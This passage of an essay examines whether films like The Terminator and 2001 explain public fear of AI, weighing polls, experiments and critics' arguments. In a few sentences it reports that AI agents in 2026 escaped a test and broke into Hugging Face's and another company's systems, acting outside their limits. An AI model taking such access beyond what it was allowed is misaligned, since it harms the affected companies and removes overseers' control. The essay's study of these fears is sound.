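| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
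| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the warnings distracted people from present harms, the figures for those harms should be negative. Only one is, and that effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, none of the figures for likelihood and impact was statistically significant, although the −0.42 came very close.

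In every group of the third experiment, people rated AI as less capable of causing existential risks than present harms, and rated existential risks as less likely. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd if they were thinking of human extinction. Perhaps people who doubted that extinction would happen also rated its impact lower.

These results are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about biased algorithms. But they don't show how a parliamentary committee with limited time would choose among dangers, because a person rating a list can rate every danger highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI as humanlike, therefore regards the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unresolved.

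In the experiments, reading a few headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point, without anyone watching a film. Someone who has read such headlines for years might blame *The Terminator* for a worry that came mostly from the news. This fits the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, in which written statements slightly affected support for AI but pictures of film villains alone had no detectable effect.

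Calling a warning "science fiction" also frames it, by suggesting that nobody needs to act on the danger. When Hoes announced the results, she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding but objects strongly to that phrase. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* uses the milder word "theoretical". The experiments didn't test how either label affects readers.

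Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people to find wording that changes minds. They argue that the public responds more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health than to extinction. They are campaigners who want to mobilise people, and the messages that do this best do not necessarily give the most accurate picture of AI.

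The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a test of several short definitions of AI. The two most effective ones helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data, and made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. About a fifth of all participants said that their understanding had changed. If such definitions also work in newspapers, a reporter could use a sentence or two to weaken the impression that AI has a mind of its own.

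### Readers who never saw the film

The Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked Germans aged 16 and over which intelligent machines they knew from films, books or comics. According to Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction*, 76% named the Terminator. Some of them have probably never watched the films, just as the student in Budapest felt influenced by *The Terminator* without having seen it.

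News reports could produce this kind of knowledge because they can frame an event using very little of the plot. A reporter who calls an incident "a Skynet moment" suggests that the machine acted for itself, that it was hostile and that worse will follow. Readers can absorb all this even if they know only that Skynet is the computer that tries to kill everyone. They may also be less wary of these suggestions than a cinema audience would be, because the comparison appears in a factual report.

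There is little direct evidence that borrowed stories in the news shape how people see AI. In the 2020 survey by Brewer and colleagues, following technology news predicted whether people described AI as a Pandora's box or as social progress. People could have learned these frames from the news, but those who already had strong hopes or fears about AI may also have followed the news more closely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that humanlike descriptions may make speculative machines easier to picture, but adds that researchers still need to test this.

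An experiment could use a little-known film, such as *Colossus*, and recruit only people who had never heard of it. Researchers would write three versions of a report about a real incident. The first would give only the facts, the second would add a warning that such systems might seize control, and the third would add the same warning and compare the incident with *Colossus*, in which a defence computer takes over the world. If people who read the comparison were more likely to expect real AI to pursue its own goals than people who read only the warning, the comparison would have passed on the film's idea of AI. If those two groups gave the same answers but were both more worried than people who read only the facts, the warning would explain the added worry.

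Even a clear result would not show whether *The Terminator* was needed to frighten readers. Reporters had Pandora's box and Frankenstein's monster long before the film, and without it they might have described the same incidents with an older story and frightened readers just as much.

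## What the public says about AI risk, and whether fiction explains it

In the autumn of 2026, several polling organisations asked Americans whether AI might end humanity. In one poll 73% were concerned about this, and in another 33% saw a high risk of it. Much of this gap comes from how the questions were worded. HAL and Skynet are said to have taught people that a machine may turn on humans on its own, but most of the questions cover more than that scenario. When people have to choose, more of them worry about humans using AI to do harm than about AI turning on humans.

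### How wording moves the figure

The London firm Public First asked Americans, in a poll for the news site Politico, how great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presents all 63% as afraid, but people can call a risk moderate without being afraid of it. They may also mean different likelihoods by "moderate", since one person may use it for a 1% chance of extinction and another only for a 30% chance.

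Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The sample was 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. This wording is easy to agree with, because hardly anybody can rule out that something could potentially happen, and people can be concerned about an outcome without expecting it.

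A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked about risk instead of concern, and included extinction as one of several dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%). Respondents may have thought extinction was remote compared with these other dangers.

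The lowest figure comes from a poll of registered voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned, 38% very |
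| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, 37% at least significant |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | 9–13 October | Adults on an Ipsos panel | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that AI makes humanity extinct | 27% likely |

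The three autumn polls agree more closely than their headlines do. The shares of respondents giving the strongest answers were 38%, 37% and 33%. The match is only rough because the questions were worded differently, but it suggests that about a third of Americans take the danger very seriously and that another third will express some worry if the question allows for it.

Most voters who take the danger seriously don't treat it as a political priority. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out, leaving about 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction named AI, compared with one in eighteen of everybody else. The percentages are rounded, so this small difference may not be real. Jain's title attributes AI's low priority to voters not caring. Some of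 those who expect extinction may also think it is far off or that politicians can't prevent it, and others may have said "likely" just to express dislike of AI.

Questions about general favourability are just as sensitive. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were unsure or gave no answer. In the ABC poll, almost everybody took a side, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good. If the two samples held similar opinions, the undecided half must have split about 31 to 18 in AI's favour when made to choose. A newspaper could therefore cite the ABC poll as evidence that Americans are either more hostile to AI than in the Reuters poll or more favourable.

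Support for a policy depends on the alternatives. Politico's poll offered a choice between continued development and a pause on the grounds that AI is already "good enough", and 48% chose the pause. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Apparently, many people who choose a pause when given two options would prefer a slowdown if it were offered.

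Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can consider human control important without expecting to lose it, so this result does not show a widespread fear of losing control. It would be odd to call human control unimportant, and almost as many people gave the same priority to protecting the workforce.

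### Machines acting on their own, and people misusing them

The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked people which of the two main forms of AI risk concerned them more. Of the respondents, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. A further 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion.

The same people answered both questions, so at most 33 of the 73 percentage points can come from people who worry more about autonomous agents. At least 40 points, more than half, must come from people who worry more about misuse or who didn't pick either. Yet the survival question is worded in terms of AI systems threatening humans, which on its own would lead most readers to think of Skynet.

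CBS News and the polling firm YouGov asked 2,051 adults about both dangers on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Since both groups are majorities, some respondents must have worried about both. So Quinnipiac's 33% are the people who worry *more* about autonomous agents, and many others probably fear them too.

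People may worry more about misuse because they have seen more of it, and they don't need films to imagine a fraudster using a new tool. Distrust of the industry may also contribute. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had not much. Someone who distrusts these leaders can expect serious harm from AI even if it obeys them perfectly.

Other common fears about AI don't involve a disobedient machine either. Chapman University asks Americans every year what frightens them, and in spring 2026 AI entered the top ten for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that corrupt government officials came first, as usual, followed by another world war and then AI harming the political process. AI hurting the economy came seventh, and AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships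 were both in the top 25.

Some questions mix loss of control with misuse, so their results can't support a claim about either. The 73% who saw a high risk of AI "hacking secure computer systems" include some who imagine criminals giving the order and others who imagine an agent deciding for itself. In an even broader question from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 69.5% of adults said that AI in science and technology would "have unintended outcomes that are harmful", which could describe HAL or a program that recommends a useless drug.

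The fourth premise of the claim about HAL was that polls record the attitude that stories cause. This is true of a few of these questions at best. A viewer who learned from *2001* that a computer may turn on its crew would belong with Quinnipiac's 33%, not with the 52%. Fiction may also teach people about misuse, since *Alien* shows a company sacrificing its employees. But that lesson is about companies, which is seldom what people mean when they say that Hollywood made the public afraid of AI.

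### Old films and newer opinions

Fiction can't by itself explain why these fears changed within months, because it has stayed much the same for decades. By the autumn of 2026, *2001* was 58 years old and *The Terminator* was 42. New events can explain such a change. During that year, AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's computers, and people inside the industry warned publicly that AI might kill everyone.

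In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. About half of the people in Politico's poll believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People who believe the warnings are sincere have a reason to fear AI that doesn't come from films.

It is less clear that the events caused a sudden rise in worry, because many Americans were already worried in 2023. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help. It also reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which about six in ten saw a threat. YouGov asked 20,810 adults that year how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.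 At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

The 27-point difference between YouGov's 46% and Quinnipiac's 73% three years later is at least partly due to the wording of the questions. YouGov asked about AI *causing* the end of the human race, and Quinnipiac about AI systems that could potentially threaten it. Anyone concerned about the first should also be concerned about the second, but not necessarily the other way round, so Quinnipiac would have got a higher figure even if nobody had changed their mind.

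Repeated questions are a better guide, and they point to an earlier change. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives:

| Date | More harm than good |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% |
| March 2026 | 55% |
| September 2026 | 53% |

The whole rise came before the summer. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that over the same period the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points, to 70%. Companies were spending enormous sums on AI and building data centres that 65% of Americans didn't want in their community. Jobs and electricity bills explain the rise better than old films or runaway agents do.

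In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share of people who saw a negative impact on society from AI rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but chance alone could produce a difference of up to about four points if both samples were about the same size. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes to AI worsened in 2026, after improving for two years. That improvement counts against the claim about films, because people knew *The Terminator* just as well during those two years.

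None of this rules out a rise in the fear of extinction, which is a separate matter from attitudes to AI in daily life. A person can find a chatbot as useful as before and still be more afraid of what may come after it. Detecting a rise would require asking people the same question about extinction before and after the summer.

Fiction may better explain why people were ready to worry. The best evidence that they were is the British survey by Cave and colleagues, done well before ChatGPT. The researchers presented eight ideas, one of which was that AI might make computers "more powerful than us". Of respondents, 44% had heard of this idea in the media or in conversation, 45% were concerned about it and only 7% were excited. Three in ten thought it likely to come true, and 16% thought it unlikely. In each age group, between 20% and 23% expected it to affect them in their lifetime. So a large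 minority already knew the idea, disliked it and found it believable when few of them could have met a machine that made it plausible.

Their figures also allow a rough test of how familiarity affects attitudes. Across the eight ideas, the share of people who had heard of an idea correlates strongly with the share who thought it likely (r = 0.82), but not with the share who were concerned about it (r = 0.03). For example, more than half had heard that AI would make daily life easier, and few were concerned about it. If stories work by making ideas familiar, this suggests that they make a machine takeover seem more likely without making it more frightening. But eight ideas are very few, and the causation could run the other way, because people talk more about things that seem likely to happen.

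Fiction and recent events could also work together. News of a runaway agent might alarm people more if they already have Skynet in mind, so fiction could contribute to a rise in worry in 2026 even though the films hadn't changed. If so, worry should have risen more among people who know the films well than among people who don't. A pollster could test this by asking about films in a survey of people who had already answered questions about AI before the summer.

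Differences between age groups in the US don't suggest that films strongly influence attitudes to AI. People aged 40 and over include nearly everyone who saw the first two *Terminator* films when they were new, and have had the longest to absorb such stories. Yet in the ABC poll 53% of them called AI bad for society, compared with 65% of people under 30. People under 30 were also more likely than those over 60 to worry about the pace of development, according to Fortune, and Gallup found that young adults had turned against AI the most. Young people's answers may partly reflect having more of their working lives ahead of them. These polls also asked about general favourability and the speed of development, and fear of a machine revolt could vary differently with age.

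Views also differ by party. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. In Politico's poll, 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. Democrats and Republicans have presumably seen much the same blockbusters, so politics is a more obvious explanation for the gap than fiction. Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", and people often follow politicians they trust on subjects they can't judge for themselves.

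### Friendlier robots in other countries

Another test is to compare countries. According to a popular argument, the Japanese grew up with friendly robots such as Astro Boy and Americans with the Terminator, so the Japanese should be less afraid. This argument has some support. Cave and colleagues cite evidence that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than the British about the idea of AI as a friend.

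Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that Japanese people were less positive about robots than the stereotype of a robot-loving Japan suggests. *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (2007) surveyed 467 people from seven countries, about half of them from universities and the rest from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The Americans had the most positive attitudes and the Mexicans the most negative. The study can't rank nations reliably, because it averaged only 67 people per country and many of them were owners or fans of a robot dog. It does show that people can like robots even in a country that makes films about hostile ones, such as *The Terminator*.

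In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues ran a larger survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. They asked what feelings or emotions the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, and sorted the answers into groups. The "worrying" group includes vague unease as well as concerns about job losses, surveillance and a machine takeover. The last column gives the share of people who had heard of AI and thought it would be mostly bad for society.

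| Country | Worrying | Futuristic | Mostly bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 21% | 15% |
| Australia | 31% | 22% | 14% |
| France | 31% | 20% | 14% |
| United States | 30% | 19% | 17% |
| Brazil | 21% | 34% | 7% |
| South Korea | 14% | 38% | 8% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 19% | 4% |
| India | 9% | 24% | 8% |

People in the four most worried countries watch a lot of Hollywood films, as one would expect if Hollywood spread the fear. These countries are also rich, but so is South Korea, where far fewer people were worried. South Koreans often mentioned voice assistants and home automation in their answers, so perhaps AI was more familiar to them. Still, 61% of them expected AI to weaken personal relationships, compared with 34% to 50% in the other seven countries.

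The low figures for India and Nigeria may be unreliable. The samples came from online panels, which in poorer countries over-represent people in cities. In India, 70% of the participants were men and the average age was 30. Kelley and colleagues also warn that members of Indian panels are known to give answers they think will please.

None of these studies measured how friendly each country's fictional robots are, and a few well-known examples are a poor substitute. In the Tamil blockbuster *Enthiran* (2010), a rival scientist fits a robot with a destructive chip, and it builds an army of copies of itself and terrorises Chennai. India's low level of worry therefore can't come from a lack of killer robots in its films.

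In a more recent survey, conducted online on 3–6 November 2026, the research firm Russian Field and the science magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults in Russia whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026), 18% thought them definitely justified and 41% more justified than not, while 31% thought them exaggerated and 10% couldn't say. The newspaper says that more than 60% thought the fears justified, but its figures add up to 59%.

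The question is unusually close to the fear that HAL is supposed to have spread, since it covers only loss of control. But it doesn't measure worry, because a person can think a fear is justified without sharing it. The 59% also doesn't show whether Russians are more afraid of runaway machines than Americans are, because the Americans answered different questions.

The Russian age groups are more useful. The share who thought the fears justified was 49% among people aged 18 to 29, 55% from 30 to 44, 62% from 45 to 59, and 68% from 60 up. Many of the Russians now in their late forties and fifties grew up with *The Adventures of Elektronik* (1979), a Soviet television film about a kind robot boy who wants to become human. If seeing friendly robots on screen in childhood made people trust real machines, this generation should be less worried than the younger one that grew up with Hollywood films,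 but it is more worried. Older people may distrust new technology whatever they watched as children. Yet in the United States younger people think worse of AI, so age doesn't have the same effect everywhere, and neither pattern appears to result from a particular set of films.

### Films in people's own words

If films caused these fears, some people should mention them when they explain their views, but Cave and colleagues found that few did. Of the 14 people who mentioned fiction when they described AI, 12 named a film or series. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), about a robot boy who longs for his human mother's love, perhaps only because its title contains the words in the question. Two people named *The Terminator*, two *Star Trek*, one *I, Robot* and one *Star Wars*.

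More people expressed anxiety in these answers than mentioned fiction. About 48 people (7.7%) did so without prompting, and 36 of them wrote only a short answer such as "scary" or "creepy". One worried that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". These people may have had a film in mind and not mentioned it. A quarter of all the answers described AI in terms of robots, which Cave and colleagues attribute partly to films' tendency to give AI a body.

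Fewer people with lower incomes and less education (39%) than better-off people (47%) had heard of the idea that computers might become more powerful than us. This also surprised Cave and colleagues, because they think that tabloids emphasise the idea. More men (48%) than women (39%) had heard of it, and the researchers suggest that this is because science fiction has mostly aimed at adolescent boys.

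In the eight-country survey, 40% of people said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, compared with 45% who named social media and 42% who named television reports. Only 13% named their own experience of products that use AI. A few people felt strongly about the films they mentioned. An American asked whether nobody watched films any more, because in science fiction "It ALWAYS ends badly". An Australian was impressed by the technology's potential but could also imagine it as "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)". A Brazilian described the same fear, that a machine would become too autonomous and turn on people, but didn't mention any film.

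Kelley and colleagues put answers such as "Skynet" or "Terminator" in the futuristic group, so one can't use this survey to count how many worried people had films in mind. Somebody who wrote only "Skynet" would not have counted as worried, even if they meant it as a warning. This makes the South Korean result harder to interpret, because South Korea had the fewest worried answers and the most futuristic ones of the five richer countries. Some of those futuristic answers may have expressed fear, though many just called AI advanced.

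People who cite a film may be afraid of something else. After the Associated Press poll of autumn 2026, a reporter spoke to Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota. He brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to that. But his main concern was losing his job, and the future he could picture in detail was a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Those trucks would be under full human control. A researcher who searched his answers for film titles, rather than recording his greatest worry, would count him as evidence that *The Terminator* frightens people.

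The pollsters cited above didn't ask why a machine would turn on people, so their results can't show whether the public imagines unexplained motives. A pollster could ask everyone who worries about autonomous agents what they think such an agent would do, and why. One person might answer that its makers had rewarded the wrong behaviour, and another that it would simply decide it didn't need humans. Both would be counted in Quinnipiac's 33%, but only the second would have described a machine like Skynet in the 1984 film *The Terminator*.

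## Whether the stories help or hinder public understanding

Somebody who fears a machine like Skynet may have understood something important about AI, or may be worrying about the wrong kind of machine. People who study and make such stories disagree about which is more common, partly because they want different things from a story. A film could make people pay more attention to AI risk without making their beliefs more accurate. In this section, a story helps understanding if people who know it can better judge what could go wrong with a real system and how likely that is.

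### Malice and metal bodies

The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre made a detailed case against the best-known stories in their 2018 report. It goes roughly like this:

1. Famous stories are mostly about hostile, humanlike robots, which have little to do with current AI research.
2. Most people know little about the technology, so they get their expectations from such stories and from the few applications they have used.
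3. False fears draw attention away from problems that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy.
4. So the stories misdirect public debate, and governments may regulate the wrong things.

The report also explains why the stories are so alike. A film needs something to show, and an actor can play a robot but not a lending program. Conflict is more gripping than harmony. Studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes, and newspapers short of time use pictures everyone recognises.

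According to the report, both fear and exaggerated hopes can mislead people. In 1954, for example, an American official promised that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter". Some workshop participants thought that fear of nuclear accidents had helped, because it made engineers take safety seriously from early on. Genetically modified crops, by contrast, became a focus for anger about globalisation and corporate power, which drew debate away from the risks and benefits of the crops.

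The third premise is true only if fear of one danger reduces concern about others, and the best available evidence is against this. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not make people care less about AI's present harms, and more Americans worry about misuse than about machines acting on their own. The premise could still be true of ministers and newspaper editors, who can deal with only a few subjects at a time, but the report relied on expert discussion and did not test this.

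It has also become harder to call the fears false. In a case study on climate change, the Royal Society's *AI narratives* suggested that humanlike AI might be decades or centuries away, if it is possible at all. The project's page now carries a notice that it may not reflect the Society's current position. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so systems that act outside their limits are a present problem. The complaint about bodies has held up better, because those agents had none and anyone watching for a robot would have missed them.

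### Warnings with a Terminator attached

Campaigners who want the public to take AI risk seriously have a different complaint. Emilia Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers such as nuclear weapons and AI. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that when the institute first spoke about the dangers of AI, every press report on its work included a Terminator. She objects that the picture suggests a scheming machine, whereas real systems have no malevolence.

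Campaigners also fear that such pictures make their warnings easy to dismiss. Readers know that *The Terminator* is fiction, so if a warning about real AI appears under a picture from the film, they may decide that the warning is fiction too. Jensen Huang's phrase "science fiction narrative" also associates such warnings with fiction.

Film references are a serious problem only if a warning convinces fewer people when it mentions the Terminator than when it doesn't. Nobody seems to have tested exactly that. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, support for AI was lowest among people who saw film villains and also read that AI could end humanity. That is the opposite of what we would expect if the films made people dismiss the warning, though the difference may have been due to chance. The best evidence for the campaigners comes from a climate film, *The Day After Tomorrow*. After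 seeing it, British cinema audiences were more worried about climate change but thought extreme events less likely.

Researchers could test the campaigners' complaint directly and cheaply by showing three groups the same warning from the same scientist, one with a picture of a Terminator, one with a photograph of a data centre and one with no picture, and asking how believable it was. Until somebody does this, the complaint is plausible but unproven. About a third of Americans now take the risk of extinction very seriously despite decades of Terminator pictures, but the figure might have been higher or lower without them.

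The complaint that the stories misdirect debate implies that people believe them too readily, while the complaint that they make warnings easy to dismiss implies that people don't believe the warnings enough. Different people could be making these opposite mistakes, in which case a survey that reports only the average would miss both effects.

### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher, has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, but in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) he rejects Hollywood's help. LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning, traces the phrase in the title to a talk he gave in 2003.

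He argues that authors choose events to make a good story rather than to predict what will happen. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, because they wouldn't be fun to watch. What happens in a story is therefore not evidence of what real machines will do. It is a mistake to say that AI must be dangerous because of Skynet, or that a machine revolt can't happen because it happens in *The Terminator*.

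Yudkowsky objects to using the films even as a starting point, though nobody claims that they are true and it would save the effort of thinking everything through again. He argues that a story has to commit to one course of events. An author can't give the hero a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%, as Yudkowsky does in a parody. Every added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely, just as every extra premise makes the claim about HAL less likely.

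He also thinks most of the work lies in finding the possibilities worth considering. He measures this work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities, so picking out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities takes ten bits. He treats the future shown in *The Matrix* as a claim that needs about 100 bits. Someone who starts a discussion by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has skipped nearly all of that work. A journalist who asks whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.* leaves out the futures that no film has shown.

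Yudkowsky admits he has made the mistake himself. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such technology and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries. He allows that Vinge's choice might carry some weight as the opinion of a thoughtful author.

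An invented case can expose a gap in an argument, even though it can't show how likely something is. Anyone who believes that a machine is safe as long as it pursues the goal its makers gave it should find *Colossus* troubling, because its computer prevents war by ruling the world. Like a thought experiment in philosophy, the example works even though none of it happened. Finding out whether a real system might do something similar would require studying real systems.

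Unlike the logical point, Yudkowsky's further claim that people rely on remembered films instead of thinking for themselves needs survey evidence. He observes that people talk about a film's events as if they had happened on another planet, treating them as a case to learn from rather than a prophecy. Research on how examples that are easy to remember affect judgement makes his claim plausible. The students in Budapest only partly fit his account, because many used films to describe a terrible future but most didn't expect one. A better test would be to remind half of a group about *The Matrix*, ask everyone to list ways AI could go wrong, and compare how varied the two halves' answers are.

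### Fiction as a rehearsal

James Cameron's "I warned you" depends on a more favourable view of fiction. He said it to CTV News in 2023 when asked about scientists who were warning of AI, and he said he shared their concern. He most feared the use of AI in weapons. He thought that companies building AI for profit were teaching it greed, and that those building it for defence were teaching it paranoia. After the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) repeated his worry that with such weapons "you have no ability to de-escalate". More than forty years after the first *Terminator* film, he told Ferguson and Freri, in *James Cameron opens up on AI, future Terminator films*, that the world was on the brink of what had once been science fiction.

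Scholars usually make a more modest version of the argument, which is that people can't prepare for a danger they have never imagined, and stories help them prepare by letting them imagine losing control of a machine. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) quotes the science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan's view that such storytelling "has the capacity to serve as a warning", but accepts that apocalyptic stories may also undermine confidence in useful AI. In *A Conversation on AI, Science Fiction, and Work*, Määttä, Bodén and Godhe quote Karl-Heinz Steinmüller, who calls science fiction "a unique medium" for discussing the prospects and hazards of technology.

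The argument needs evidence that people who know the stories recognise a real danger sooner or respond to it better. National Geographic credits HAL with giving people the idea that they might lose control of intelligent machines, but even if this is right, having the idea is only a first step towards being prepared. The best example is still Reagan's question about *WarGames*, which led to security measures against human intruders, not confused machines. The survey by Cave and colleagues offers a little indirect support, since the ideas that more people had heard of were also the ones that more people thought likely. No experiment described here tested whether a film made anyone better at spotting a fault in a real system.

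"I warned you" is also a hard claim to disprove, because if no disaster happens, perhaps people listened to the warning. *Terminator 2* did give a date for its war, 29 August 1997, and the war didn't happen. Anyone who credits film-makers with foresight should count such misses too, because there are so many films about AI that some are bound to resemble the news.

Even so, the 1984 film contains a useful lesson. Reese says the military had connected its new computer to everything and trusted it with control. A viewer could reasonably conclude that no single computer should control every weapon. That precaution would help against a programming error, a hacker or a machine with goals of its own, so the viewer doesn't need to know why Skynet attacked. Other precautions depend on knowing the cause. The film can't teach people how to choose a reward for a cleaning robot, for example. A story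 with an unexplained motive can therefore prepare people to limit a machine's power, but not to build a machine that is less likely to misuse it.

### Machines that stand for people

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who specialises in science fiction, thinks much of this discussion takes the films too literally. In *Terminator won't save us*, an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, she argues that science fiction uses technology to tell stories about people. The AI has to become all-powerful, magical or mysterious to serve those stories. Real AI is none of these things, so the films are a poor guide to it.

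Hermann (2020), in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, reads *The Terminator* as a story about the wish for a saviour and *Ex Machina* as one about a woman's emancipation. She adds that the replicants of *Blade Runner* and the working robots of *I, Robot* are in effect slaves, so their stories are about exploitation and racism. On this reading, Ava's treatment of Caleb in *Ex Machina* is not evidence of how a real robot would treat the man who let it out. It also matters less whether the film explains her motive, because viewers already understand why people escape from captivity.

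Hermann (2024), in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, treats Skynet as an image of oppressive government, a system that nobody can argue with. Her example of AI taking over this role is the 2020 television version of *Brave New World*, in which an AI called Indra runs the world state that people run in Aldous Huxley's novel. She is sure that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* would replace its impenetrable court with an impenetrable AI.

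The essay *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* goes further, arguing that we can learn nothing about future robots from a film about enslaved household robots, because its robots represent underprivileged people. That is too strong as a general rule. Kubrick told Gelmis what computer theorists expected of advanced machines, and presented HAL's breakdown as something that could happen to such a machine. Heffernan's *Orga is not Mecha* (2023) explains this by suggesting that AI scientists had seduced Kubrick with a story of their own, and that *A.I.*, a film he had planned for years and Spielberg eventually made, returned the subject to fiction. If so, Kubrick was mistaken about computers, but *2001* was still partly about them. Hermann herself accepts that fictional AI can express real fears of uncontrolled technology as well as fears about power.

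The evidence on what audiences take from fiction is mixed, and it can't settle how critics should interpret a story. *The Hunger Games* changed readers' views of what citizens may do to an unjust government, which is the kind of human lesson Hermann has in mind. But people in Horstmann and Krämer's survey who remembered more robot villains were also slightly more likely to expect real robots to rebel, so some viewers may take the fictional machines literally.

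Hermann also claims that science fiction distracts people from present problems, such as predictive policing that unfairly targets minorities. This is the same as the Royal Society's third premise, and the same evidence counts against it. Reading the stories as metaphors also doesn't show that the literal danger is imaginary, just as reading a fictional flood as a metaphor for grief doesn't show that rivers never flood. She writes that people must not think of AI as an "almighty, mystical and uncontrollable force". "Almighty" and "mystical" describe AI in films well, but only engineers and their tests can show whether a real system is uncontrollable.

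### Calls for new stories

Many of the people who dislike the old stories want new ones. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in summer 2020 about which stories about AI were missing. All the scholars thought existing stories swung unhelpfully between AI as a threat and AI as a cure for everything. They wanted stories about ordinary uses, such as gardening, caring for the elderly or tracking bird migration, and about what people might want from AI.

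Chubb and colleagues conclude that the dominant stories "distract and mislead" the public. Their interviews can't establish that, because the researchers asked only experts what misleads people. They acknowledge that they studied experts' beliefs about the stories, not the stories themselves.

Scientific American describes several attempts to imagine AI differently. Nina Beguš, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a discipline called "artificial humanities", which would use fiction and philosophy to explore what AI could become. The Future of Life Institute has run a competition in which teams design futures with friendly AI, including one where a central AI shares out goods fairly. It also supports a television scriptwriting contest. In one winning script, AI serves everybody in a town equally until a rare murder unsettles the residents.

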